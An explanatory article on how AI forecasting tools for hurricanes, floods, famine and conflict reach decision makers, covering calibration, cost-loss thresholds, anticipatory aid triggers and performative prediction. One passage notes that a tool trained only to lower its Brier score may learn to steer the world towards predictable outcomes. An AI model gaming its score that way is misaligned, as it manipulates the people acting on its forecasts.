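# The risks of relying on AI prediction tools during major world events

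## What AI prediction tools do and how a forecast reaches a decision maker

An AI prediction tool is software that uses machine learning to estimate how likely a future event is or how large it will be. Machine learning software finds patterns in past data, while an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Weather services, aid agencies, health ministries and armed forces use these tools to forecast storms, famines, epidemics and wars, mostly alongside older methods. There is usually a specialist between the software and the decision, such as a storm forecaster or an intelligence analyst. The decision maker is often someone else, such as a minister, emergency manager, aid director or commander.

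The term "AI prediction tool" covers software with little in common. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, ranges from flood prediction to chatbots and evacuation simulations. Its working group declined to give general maturity scores because a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another. A buyer therefore has to start with a given tool's inputs and outputs.

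### Four kinds of tool

Models of physical hazards estimate what the atmosphere, a river or a fire will do next. Traditional weather models start from present conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same conditions but, instead of solving equations, applies relationships between variables such as pressure, wind and temperature that it has learned from decades of global weather records, as the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains. Because it runs much faster, forecasters can run it many times with small variations to produce an ensemble, and the spread among the runs roughly indicates the uncertainty.

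For a hurricane, AI models produce a set of possible tracks with a wind speed along each. Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios per storm, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official American forecasts, began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the model blends its forecasters consult. Some people in the field are uncomfortable with this. Franklin, a former NHC forecaster, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster".

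Statistical early-warning models for disease, hunger and conflict look for patterns that preceded past outbreaks, shortages or fighting, because they have no equations of motion to work from. A typical example is *VIEWS*, a conflict model that the Peace Research Institute Oslo runs with Uppsala University. It uses records of past fighting to predict the number of deaths for each month up to 36 months ahead, by country and by map square about 55 km across. It also estimates the probability that deaths will pass a set threshold. In April 2026 the VIEWS team reported early work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on using these forecasts as triggers for aid and insurance payments. Disease models work the same way, using case counts and hospital admissions to forecast a range for the coming weeks.

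Hunger warning systems use a wider mix of methods. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US aid agency USAID began funding in 1985, combines satellite data, market monitoring and analysts' judgment into written scenarios for about 30 countries. The World Food Programme's HungerMap uses mobile surveys to track access to food in near real time, so it mainly shows current conditions. *CERES* (2026), the paper that describes both, proposes a system that produces probabilities instead. It argues that a probability lets an agency commit money in proportion to the risk, while a classification makes it wait until conditions cross a threshold.

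A language-model forecaster takes a question in ordinary words, with a closing date, and whatever news it can find, and returns a probability, usually with a written assessment. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI write that within the previous year AI became able to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. They count forecasting among the basic functions of statecraft.

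Governments got this kind of forecast from people before software could produce it. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) names the RAND forecasting initiative, which advises the US government, and the UK's Cosmic Bazaar as official users of techniques that grew out of a tournament for human forecasters. In that tournament, 9,480 people answered questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. A language model can also give probabilities for such questions, so an agency can score it directly against its human forecasters. The written assessment needs separate treatment, because a fluent explanation does not make the probability beside it more accurate.

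Simulators take a starting situation and a set of actors with rules or instructions, and generate one or more courses of events that could follow. The actors may be households choosing when to flee a flood or language models playing rival governments. SAPEA's review describes fire services that train on AI-enhanced simulations, and "digital twins", which are virtual copies of a city or a stretch of infrastructure that sensors keep up to date. *AI and the Future of Conflict*, a research programme at the Washington think tank CSIS, covers wargames and decision support that can shape how leaders see their options, the risks and the time they have. It calls for developers to test such systems for overconfidence and other faults before any planning staff adopts them.

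If 700 of 1,000 simulated crises end in a ceasefire, the 70% describes the simulator. Treating it as the chance of a real ceasefire is a mistake unless someone has shown that the simulated starting positions and actors' behaviour resemble the real ones. Hurricane ensembles need the same kind of evidence, but forecasters can compare the share of runs that produce each outcome with what happens, several times a day through every storm of a season, which is impossible for a war that has not occurred.

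### Reading and scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, of an event that somebody can later judge to have happened or not. The quality of the forecast depends first on the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen in general. A 20% chance of war within a year would be alarming for two countries whose neighbours go to war once a century, but it adds no information about a border that sees fighting every five years, because 20% is already the base rate there.

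A single forecast can rarely prove a forecaster wrong, because events given a 70% chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten. The test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes over many forecasts. Similarly, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 90% ranges. Forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are more extreme, or their ranges narrower, than their record justifies.

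According to *CERES*, no existing famine early-warning system keeps a fully public, machine-readable record of every prediction and outcome, and outsiders cannot measure a system's calibration without one.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

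(*p* − *o*)²

A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each and nine happen, the average score is 0.09, which is good. If only six happen, the average is 0.33, and the forecaster would have done better to say 50% every time. Forecasts of 60% for those same ten events would have averaged 0.24.

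The Brier score is easy to misread when events are rare. Suppose that serious fighting breaks out in 5 of every 100 districts each month. A model that gives every district a 5% probability every month has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.0475, but it is useless to an aid director who wants to know which districts to supply. A low score, such as a vendor's 0.04 for a famine model, therefore means little until it is compared with the score of a baseline, a simple forecast that the tool has to beat, such as the base rate or "no change from last month".

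### From aircraft data to an evacuation order

Records of Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, show how measurements led to decisions. Early on Thursday 8 October, the storm was over the southern Gulf. An Air Force Reserve aircraft had dropped an instrument into it that measured winds averaging 76 knots in the lowest layer of air, and a second aircraft was scanning it with radar. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) records that the forecaster on duty, Papin, used such readings to estimate the storm's maximum sustained wind at 70 knots. The estimate involved some judgment because it relied partly on an experimental method that uses radar measurements to estimate wind at the height where people feel it.

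The physics-based models had the storm further west than the AI models did. Papin kept the official track close to the previous one and relied on two aids, the average of DeepMind's ensemble and a corrected blend of models known as HCCA, because these had been the Center's best track guidance that year. Papin forecast winds of 95 knots in 24 hours, which was near the top of the models' range and just short of major hurricane strength.

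The National Hurricane Center published the forecast on its *Hurricane Isaias Graphics* page as a written discussion, wind-speed probabilities, a warning map, key messages and a "cone" that widens along the expected track. In the key messages, the Center told residents of the warning area to follow local officials and "evacuate if told to do so", leaving the decision to order an evacuation to those officials.

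Officials had already begun to act. The Center had issued the first coastal watches on Wednesday, partly because projections on the eastern side of its guidance showed a stronger, faster storm (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). At 5 p.m. that day, Okaloosa County, home to the resort of Destin, declared an emergency (Crestview News Bulletin, *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias*, 2026). By Thursday, seven Florida counties were under evacuation orders, and Governor Ron DeSantis said people were leaving the low-lying coast (Wood, *Officials have ordered evacuations along the Gulf coast in seven counties*, 2026). Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, ordered visitors out of Baldwin County the same day (ABC News, *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties*, 2026). Isaias came ashore near Destin on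 Friday evening with winds of 105 mph. More than 800,000 customers lost power (AccuWeather, *LIVE*, 2026).

Uncertainty could have been lost at several points on this path. The first was inside the DeepMind aid, because the average of an ensemble is a single track, and a tight bundle of tracks can have the same average as a wide one. Papin's choice was another. The discussion describes the split between AI and physics models, but its table of positions gives only one latitude and one longitude for each time, so a briefing that copied only the table would have omitted the disagreement.

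The cone restores some uncertainty to the forecast, but it doesn't show how uncertain the current storm's track is. The National Hurricane Center draws the cone from circles along the track, each large enough to hold two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors over the previous five years, according to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at 24 hours, 62 at 48 hours and 200 at five days. These radii are the same whether the models agree or differ widely. By design, the storm's centre should leave the cone about one time in three.

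*Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* reports that nearly half of more than 2,800 Floridians surveyed wrongly assumed that the hurricane forecast cone showed every possible track. In 2022 Hurricane Ian struck near Fort Myers less than 36 hours after the line down the middle of the cone had pointed near Tampa Bay, and the flooding reached well outside the cone. For 2026 the National Hurricane Center is also testing a cone sized to contain 90% of past storm positions.

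A straight line between the positions forecast for Isaias on Friday afternoon and early Saturday in Papin's table meets the coast near the Alabama-Florida border. The storm made landfall some 50 to 60 nautical miles further east, near the edge of the cone. The evacuation orders covered the coast on both sides of the line, so they did not depend on its accuracy.

Numbers on the same briefing page can also mean different things. The Center's 95 knots was a best estimate that could have been too high or too low. Its forecasts of peak storm surge are near worst cases. Henson explains that the Center sets them so that the water should exceed the stated maximum only 10% of the time. ABC News reported that Isaias could bring 9 feet of surge to parts of Florida. An emergency manager who read the wind speed as a maximum would have misjudged the danger, as would one who read the 9 feet as the most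 likely depth, if that figure came from the Center's surge forecast.

A conflict map takes this process further by replacing the number with a colour. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows VIEWS forecasts for the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023 as red squares, which are darker where the model predicted more deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. (The paper is promoting a rival model, which predicted eight such squares.) Even a perfect average would leave out how likely the different outcomes are. Suppose one square has a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 200, while in another about 20 people are almost certain to die. Both have an expected toll of about 20, so they get the same shade of red, but an aid director might want an evacuation plan for the first and a standing clinic in the second.

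Conflict researchers know that a single predicted number is of limited use when uncertainty is high. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, therefore predicts a full distribution instead. PRIO's *VIEWS Prediction Competition* required entrants to forecast deaths as a probability distribution for the same reason. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, calls its forecasts "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties" in a statement from PRIO. Whether a minister hears that caveat depends on who prepares the briefing.

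Some of a forecast's uncertainty is inevitably lost in the final decision, because a county must either order an evacuation or not. But the information officials receive can still include the forecast's range until they decide.

### An overconfident model and an over-trusting reader

On such a path, a model can be overconfident, and people can rely on a model more than its accuracy warrants. People often confuse these two problems. The best-known form of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It leads people to act on the machine's errors and to miss what the machine fails to flag, as when an analyst stops reading field reports from a district because it is blank on the map. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

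Hurricane Melissa in 2025 is a fair example of a model error that need not mislead forecasters. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble. According to ECMWF, some of the physics-based runs captured the storm's rapid strengthening, though not its full extent, while the AI ensemble missed it altogether. A single miss does not prove overconfidence, since well-calibrated 90% ranges also miss one time in ten, but a model whose ensembles are repeatedly too narrow to include the outcome is overconfident by definition. Forecasters can still use such a model if they know how it tends to err. Dan Brown, operations chief at the National Hurricane Center, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one cycle to the next, and that his specialists use judgment to decide which ones to blend for a given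 storm.

The cone has the reverse problem. Its two-thirds figure is sound, since it comes from the Center's own errors, and the Center publishes the definition. Nearly half of the surveyed Floridians still trusted the cone more than that figure justifies. The same can happen with a perfectly calibrated AI tool. Of ten flood warnings at 90%, one should be a false alarm. If a duty officer ignores a contrary river gauge reading on that occasion because the software has been right nine times, the officer is showing automation bias.

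Overconfidence and automation bias can hide each other, which is a reason to measure them separately. For example, an official who has learned to read a certain tool's 90% as 70% may get good results while the tool is overconfident, and worse ones after the developer corrects it. Measuring overconfidence requires only comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, while measuring automation bias requires observing what people do, with and without the tool, when other evidence contradicts it.

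## Stating the decision and how good the forecast must be

How accurate a forecast must be depends on how it will be used. Validation therefore starts with a written statement of the decision that gives the action, who takes it, the latest time at which it still works, and the losses from acting needlessly or failing to act. For a flood, the statement might read, "By noon on Tuesday, the district commissioner decides whether to spend $2 million moving people, animals and goods off the east bank, which would prevent about $20 million in losses if the river passes 9 metres by Friday." A tester would then score forecasts of the river's height at the relevant gauge, not of rainfall across the basin, and ignore any forecast that arrives after noon on Tuesday.

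*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested AI weather models for a specific decision, when Indian farmers should plant. If they plant long before steady rain arrives, the crop may fail. Most public forecasts gave only the date the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip, so the researchers defined local onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell typical of a place's rainy season. The usual agronomic definition also rules out a dry spell in the following 30 days. Checking that would have required forecasts reaching 30 days further ahead, so the researchers replaced the dry-spell condition with one based on the normal date of the Kerala onset.

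The baseline was each area's historical average date, and the evaluation counted misses and false alarms as well as the average error in days. In the core monsoon zone, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the actual onset than the baseline. They also missed fewer onsets, but their false alarm rates were about the same as the baseline's. A farmer without savings, who may be ruined by one failed planting, therefore gains less from these models than the average error suggests. The results helped India's agriculture ministry choose two models for the forecasts it sent to about 38 million farmers in 2025.

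An accurate forecast can still come too late to act on. The way the charity GiveDirectly set up its 2022 flood pilot in Kogi, Nigeria, meant it could pay people only after major flooding had hit. In 2024, it enrolled 38,000 people in advance and used Google's AI flood forecasts to get cash to 3,250 of them before severe floods arrived.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protective action costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the event happens, and that the event has probability *p*. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs *L* if it happens and nothing if it does not, which is *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, or in other words when

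*p* > *C*/*L*

Meteorologists have studied this rule since the 1950s. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's ensemble weather model, uses the rule to work out which users the forecasts would help.

For the commissioner, *C* is $2 million and *L* is $20 million, so the threshold is 10%. Suppose the tool gives 15%, but when it does, the river floods only 6% of the time. The commissioner acts, spending $2 million each time to avert an expected loss of $1.2 million. Now suppose the tool gives 5% and the true rate is 14%. The commissioner does not act, which saves $2 million but costs $2.8 million in expectation. Either mistake wastes an average of $0.8 million each time.

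Whether an error puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold matters more than how large the error is. If the tool gives 60% and the true rate is 30%, the tool is badly overconfident, but the commissioner still makes the right decision. If it gives 9% and the true rate is 12%, it is off by only three percentage points, but each such error wastes $0.4 million. A tool therefore has to be well calibrated near the threshold of the decision it serves, which good average calibration does not guarantee.

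Comparing the tool's probability directly with *C*/*L* takes the forecast "at face value", as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) puts it. This is safe only if the forecasts are reliable. If a commissioner knows from the record that events the tool gave a 15% chance have happened 6% of the time, they should compare 6% with *C*/*L* instead.

For severe weather, typical values of *C*/*L* run from about 0.01 to 0.2, according to *GenCast*. At such low thresholds, many justified actions will turn out to have been unnecessary, so a run of false alarms does not prove that the tool has failed. The decision also depends on small probabilities, which some tools estimate badly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds, which the researchers could replay 1,000 times to find the true probability of each event. In a simulated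 city, every model overestimated rare events. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A commissioner who trusted the higher forecasts would repeatedly take unnecessary action.

To judge a tool over a whole record, a tester can add up what its users would have spent. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a model that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, gives the average expense as

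[(hits + false alarms) × *C* + misses × *L*] / number of forecasts

Suppose the river floods on 8 of 100 occasions, and the tool catches 6 of the floods, misses 2 and gives 10 false alarms. Following its warnings costs the commissioner an average of $0.72 million per occasion. Never acting would cost $1.6 million and always acting $2 million, so the tool is worth having. A factory owner on the same bank also pays $2 million for protection, but stands to lose only $4 million. Following the same warnings costs the owner an average of $0.40 million per occasion, which is more than the $0.32 million cost of ignoring them.

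The factory owner could do better with probabilities than with yes-or-no warnings, by waiting for a higher probability before acting. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single day-ahead forecast had value only for users with a *C*/*L* between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The value peaked for users whose *C*/*L* equalled the base rate, because without a forecast they would do equally well by always acting or never acting.

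### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that action prevents the entire loss, *L*. If the commissioner's trucks can save only half the goods and animals, spending $2 million prevents $10 million of losses, and the threshold doubles to 20%. In general, if action prevents a fraction *r* of the loss, the threshold is *C*/(*rL*). Overestimating *r* does the same harm as a wrong probability, and testing the forecasts will not reveal the error.

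The formula can include deaths only if someone assigns them a monetary value. Many officials would rather not, but their thresholds imply one anyway. If there is a 10% chance of a flood that would kill 20 people, an evacuation would save two lives on average. An official who refuses to spend $2 million on that evacuation is therefore valuing each life at less than $1 million. It is better to state this value and debate it than to leave it implicit in a threshold.

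The rule also assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting. A commissioner who can wait until Wednesday for a better forecast should compare acting now with waiting, and waiting is worth more when the action is irreversible. People can go home after an unnecessary evacuation, but a commander who strikes first on a 60% forecast of an attack cannot take the strike back, and the harm it does includes any war it starts.

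*C* and *L* often fall on different people. If the province pays for the evacuation and uninsured households bear the flood damage, the province will set the threshold too high when it counts only its own money. An official will set it too low when voters blame the official for every missed flood and someone else pays for the false alarms. A fund that can pay out only once a year may also have to save its money for a more likely flood.

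### Triggers agreed in advance

Many aid agencies now set the forecast threshold for acting before the season starts. In this approach, called "anticipatory action", they also agree on a plan and its funding, then release the money when a forecast passes the threshold. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, had committed $124.7 million to 25 anticipatory action frameworks in 20 countries by mid-November 2025 (CERF, 2025). Agreeing beforehand gives people time to argue about costs and puts the threshold on record, so outsiders can check it.

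*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme through which the World Food Programme pays households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. The readiness trigger is met when GloFAS, the European Commission's global flood forecasting system, gives a chance of more than 50%, up to 15 days ahead, that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge will pass its once-in-five-years level over three consecutive days. CERF, the UN's emergency response fund, then releases the first money, for warnings and supplies. The action trigger releases cash to households. It requires the government's flood centre to forecast a water level 0.85 metres above the centre's own trigger level, and GloFAS to show a sustained or rising flow for at least three days. Requiring both sources prevents an error in one from releasing the cash, but it also means that households get no cash for a flood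 that only one source forecasts.

In 2024 the Jamuna flooded severely in Bangladesh. Households began to receive 5,000 taka ($41) by mobile money on 4 July, two days before the peak. Christian and colleagues had randomly assigned 300 villages to get the cash either then or one or two months after the peak. In Nepal, they compared cash given within days of a 2022 flood with cash given about six weeks after it, in 138 villages. Across both countries, early cash raised the share of households with an acceptable diet by 4.2 percentage points in the weeks after the flood, and improved mental well-being. Once the later villages had received their money, the groups fared about equally.

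These results give a better estimate of *L* than the flood's total damage would. Villages paid late got the same sum, so early payment prevented only some weeks of worse food and greater distress. *C* is smaller than the payment, because a poor household benefits from $41 even if no flood comes. The trials could not measure the cost of a false alarm, since both floods happened and the agency had chosen the recipients beforehand. The benefit of paying early may differ by place. In northeast Nigeria, *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* found that early cash led households to take more protective measures, but did not significantly raise their short-term spending compared with cash after the shock.

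Nigeria's framework for floods on the Benue river supplements GloFAS with an AI tool, Google's Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) reports that the plan was activated on 8 September 2025 because GloFAS forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. The activation released $7 million, and help reached roughly 350,000 people. According to *Nigeria*, a workshop report from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, the flood came as predicted, but participants still wanted an early review of the framework and triggers with several layers. The World Food Programme also reported that the scheme covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region.

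One correct activation cannot show that a threshold is right, because it doesn't show how often the trigger would miss an event or raise a false alarm. This matters more as software takes over the release of funds. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) presents AI as a way to automate triggers so that preapproved aid starts instantly. Someone then has to reset the trigger whenever a model update changes how often the event follows a 50% forecast.

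### Forecasts of what an action would do

A minister often needs to know what will happen if the government acts, such as how many cases there will be if it closes the border. That requires a conditional forecast, and a tool's good record on plain forecasts does not show that it can make conditional ones.

Suppose that closing a border cuts cases by 30%, and that governments have closed borders only when they expected a severe wave. A severe wave brings 1,000 cases per 100,000 people if the border stays open, so the countries that closed had 700. Countries facing a mild wave stayed open and had 400. A model trained on these records can forecast both groups perfectly. But if it has learned only that closed borders go with 700 cases, it will also predict 700 for a country that closes its border in a mild wave, when the correct figure is 280.

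The expected severity of the wave is a confounder, meaning it is connected to both the action and the outcome. Statisticians write the plain forecast as E[cases | closed], the average number of cases among countries that closed their borders. The conditional forecast is E[cases | do(closed)], the average if somebody closed the border and changed nothing else. A model can estimate the conditional forecast if its data include every confounder, but the data seldom include a health minister's private fears.

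Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, measured this problem in shop sales, where a retailer may discount more deeply when it expects strong demand. In their simplest example, *β* is the true effect of price on sales, *ξ* is the demand that the data do not record, and *δ* is how strongly prices respond to it. A model fitted to past sales learns the effect of price as

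*β* − *δ* × Var(*ξ*) / Var(log price)

Everything after the minus sign is error, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. In simulated markets with hidden demand, extra data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effect of a price change. On real sales of breakfast cereals, the most accurate forecaster predicted the correct direction, a fall in sales after a 10% price rise, in only 84% of cases. A method designed to estimate causal effects got the direction right every time, although its forecasts were less accurate. An agency that chose its tool by forecast accuracy alone would have chosen the one that was worse at predicting how a price change affects sales.

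Assigning an action at random removes the confounder, so the flood trials could establish the effect of early cash. Nobody can assign border closures or wars at random, and the historical record covers only what happened after the action a government took. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating an epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models in the comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the campaign. In the runs without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations. The task was also easier than a minister's, because the researchers gave the models the disease's parameters and the vaccine's effectiveness.

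In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues gave the models one fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move them, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. A tool like this might correctly predict that a measure will help, but estimate the effect too poorly to show a minister whether the measure is worth *C*. An earlier pilot, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), found that adding a real change of government to the question made Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts much worse, while adding an empty "if" clause made almost no difference.

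Conditional forecasts are hard to score even in hindsight. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected what would happen under different assumptions about vaccination, restrictions and new variants. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. Only 31% of the scenario-weeks were close enough to what happened to use for checking calibration.

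### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the event it is about, which researchers call performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would act on any authoritative forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Let *R*(*p*) be the chance of the event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. If *R* changes without jumps, at least one such forecast must exist, because an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal.

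Decision makers who follow a threshold create such a jump. Suppose the commissioner's tool forecasts the chance of serious losses instead of the river's height, and that this chance is 14% if the commissioner does nothing and 1% if the commissioner acts. If the tool gives 14%, the commissioner acts and the chance falls to 1%. If it gives 1%, the commissioner does nothing and the chance stays at 14%, so no single number can be correct.

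*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for Covid, where a forecast of many cases prompts the distancing that prevents them. It proposes a conditional forecast, such as 14% if the commissioner does nothing and 1% if the commissioner acts. Both numbers stay correct whatever the commissioner decides, provided that the forecast affects losses only through that decision and there is no confounder.

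A tester who scores the plain 14% against losses will count a heeded warning as a false alarm and mark the tool down for disasters it helped to prevent. Where possible, the test should use an event that the action cannot affect. Cash and evacuations do not change a river's flow, so an auditor can score the Bahadurabad forecasts against the gauge even in a year when nobody was hurt. Epidemics and wars have no equivalent measure, because the response changes the event being forecast. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid forecasters limited this problem by looking only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

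When people heed a warning, the resulting outcomes also enter the training data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the effect as a form of distribution shift, in which present conditions differ from the data a model was trained on. If a developer retrains a casualty model on years in which people fled every forecast storm, the model may learn that strong storms kill few people, and its next forecast may lead people to stay home.

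Other forecasts bring about what they predict. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic 1948 example, a sound bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it will. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month. If a regulator publishes that figure, depositors stay calm and the chance remains 5%. If the regulator instead publishes 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0475. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts which shape events can pass demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

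Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the world as it is, from steering, or pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Either can improve a tool's score. If the public acts on a tool's forecasts, a developer who trains it only to lower its Brier score may therefore reward steering. The decision statement should also specify who will see the forecast. If only the regulator sees a forecast of a 95% chance of a bank run, it may lead to an emergency loan, but reporting the same forecast on the evening news may start the run.

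## How accurate the tools are for storms, epidemics, hunger and war

AI prediction tools have a far better record on hurricanes than on wars, with epidemics and hunger in between. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data available. The National Hurricane Center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025, fewer than usual, and could score each one within days. Developers of famine or war models have far fewer cases to learn from, spread over decades. People's choices also make epidemics and wars harder to predict than hurricanes, whose paths aren't affected by forecasts. People stay home when an epidemic worsens, and a government that plans an attack tries to hide it.

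### Hurricanes

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare the Center's official forecasts for 2025 with the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble. Their baseline for a storm's track is a statistical model that uses the storm's position and motion and the paths of past storms, but nothing about the current atmosphere. If the baseline's average error is *e*<sub>b</sub> and the forecast's is *e*<sub>f</sub>, the forecast's skill, in per cent, is

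100 × (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>f</sub>) / *e*<sub>b</sub>

A skill of 0% means a forecast is no better than the baseline, and 100% means it is perfect. The table gives the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, by lead time (how far ahead the storm's position was forecast).

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: baseline | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: baseline |
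|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 88.8 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 71.6 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 191.0 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 149.0 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 230.9 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 377.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 323.2 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 403.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had a skill of 77% at three days, compared with 72% for the official forecast. The model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones for the first three days, but slightly larger at five days. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage came later, reaching 27% at four days. The Center's own figures for track accuracy in 2025 do not support the reason the National Weather Service still gives for telling the public to focus on the official forecast, which is that it is more skilful and consistent than any single model.

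The Center's forecasters could consult the AI models while they worked, so the table does not compare unaided people with AI. It also covers few storms. The five-day figures for the Atlantic come from only 59 forecasts, many issued six hours apart for the same storm. One storm can change a model's error figures for a whole season. Hurricane Melissa raised the Atlantic track errors of the main American physics-based model, the GFS, by roughly 20% to 30% at four to seven days, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

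Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The 2025 Atlantic figures roughly agree for comparisons with single physics-based models. DeepMind's three-day error was 66.5, while the two-day errors of the GFS and the European model were 78.9 and 65.2 nautical miles. But an emergency manager who already follows the official forecast would gain less, about nine hours, based on interpolating between the official errors at 60 and 72 hours.

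The model's lead over the official forecast grew in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). However, the Atlantic had no hurricane until Isaias in October, so this figure probably comes mostly from Pacific storms, where the model had already done best at that range. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

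*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. This is a reason to test newer models on sudden turns, but it isn't evidence that they have the same weakness, because Pangu-Weather is older than DeepMind's current model.

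Official forecasters remain competitive with AI tools on wind speed. Cangialosi and colleagues show DeepMind's model ahead of them at only three of eight lead times in the 2025 Atlantic season, by less than one knot each time, although Lowry credited it with beating them at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific it was behind at all eight. The European centre's AI model produced excellent track forecasts that year but had no skill on wind speed. Its training data describe the atmosphere on a coarse grid, which understates the intensity of a hurricane's small core. The centre's physics-based model, which also has a coarse grid, had little or no skill on wind speed either. DeepMind avoided the problem by adding the recorded peak winds of past storms to its training data. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that cut the error of its single AI forecast to a third in tests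 on 2025 storms, but the correction did not yet cover the AI ensemble.

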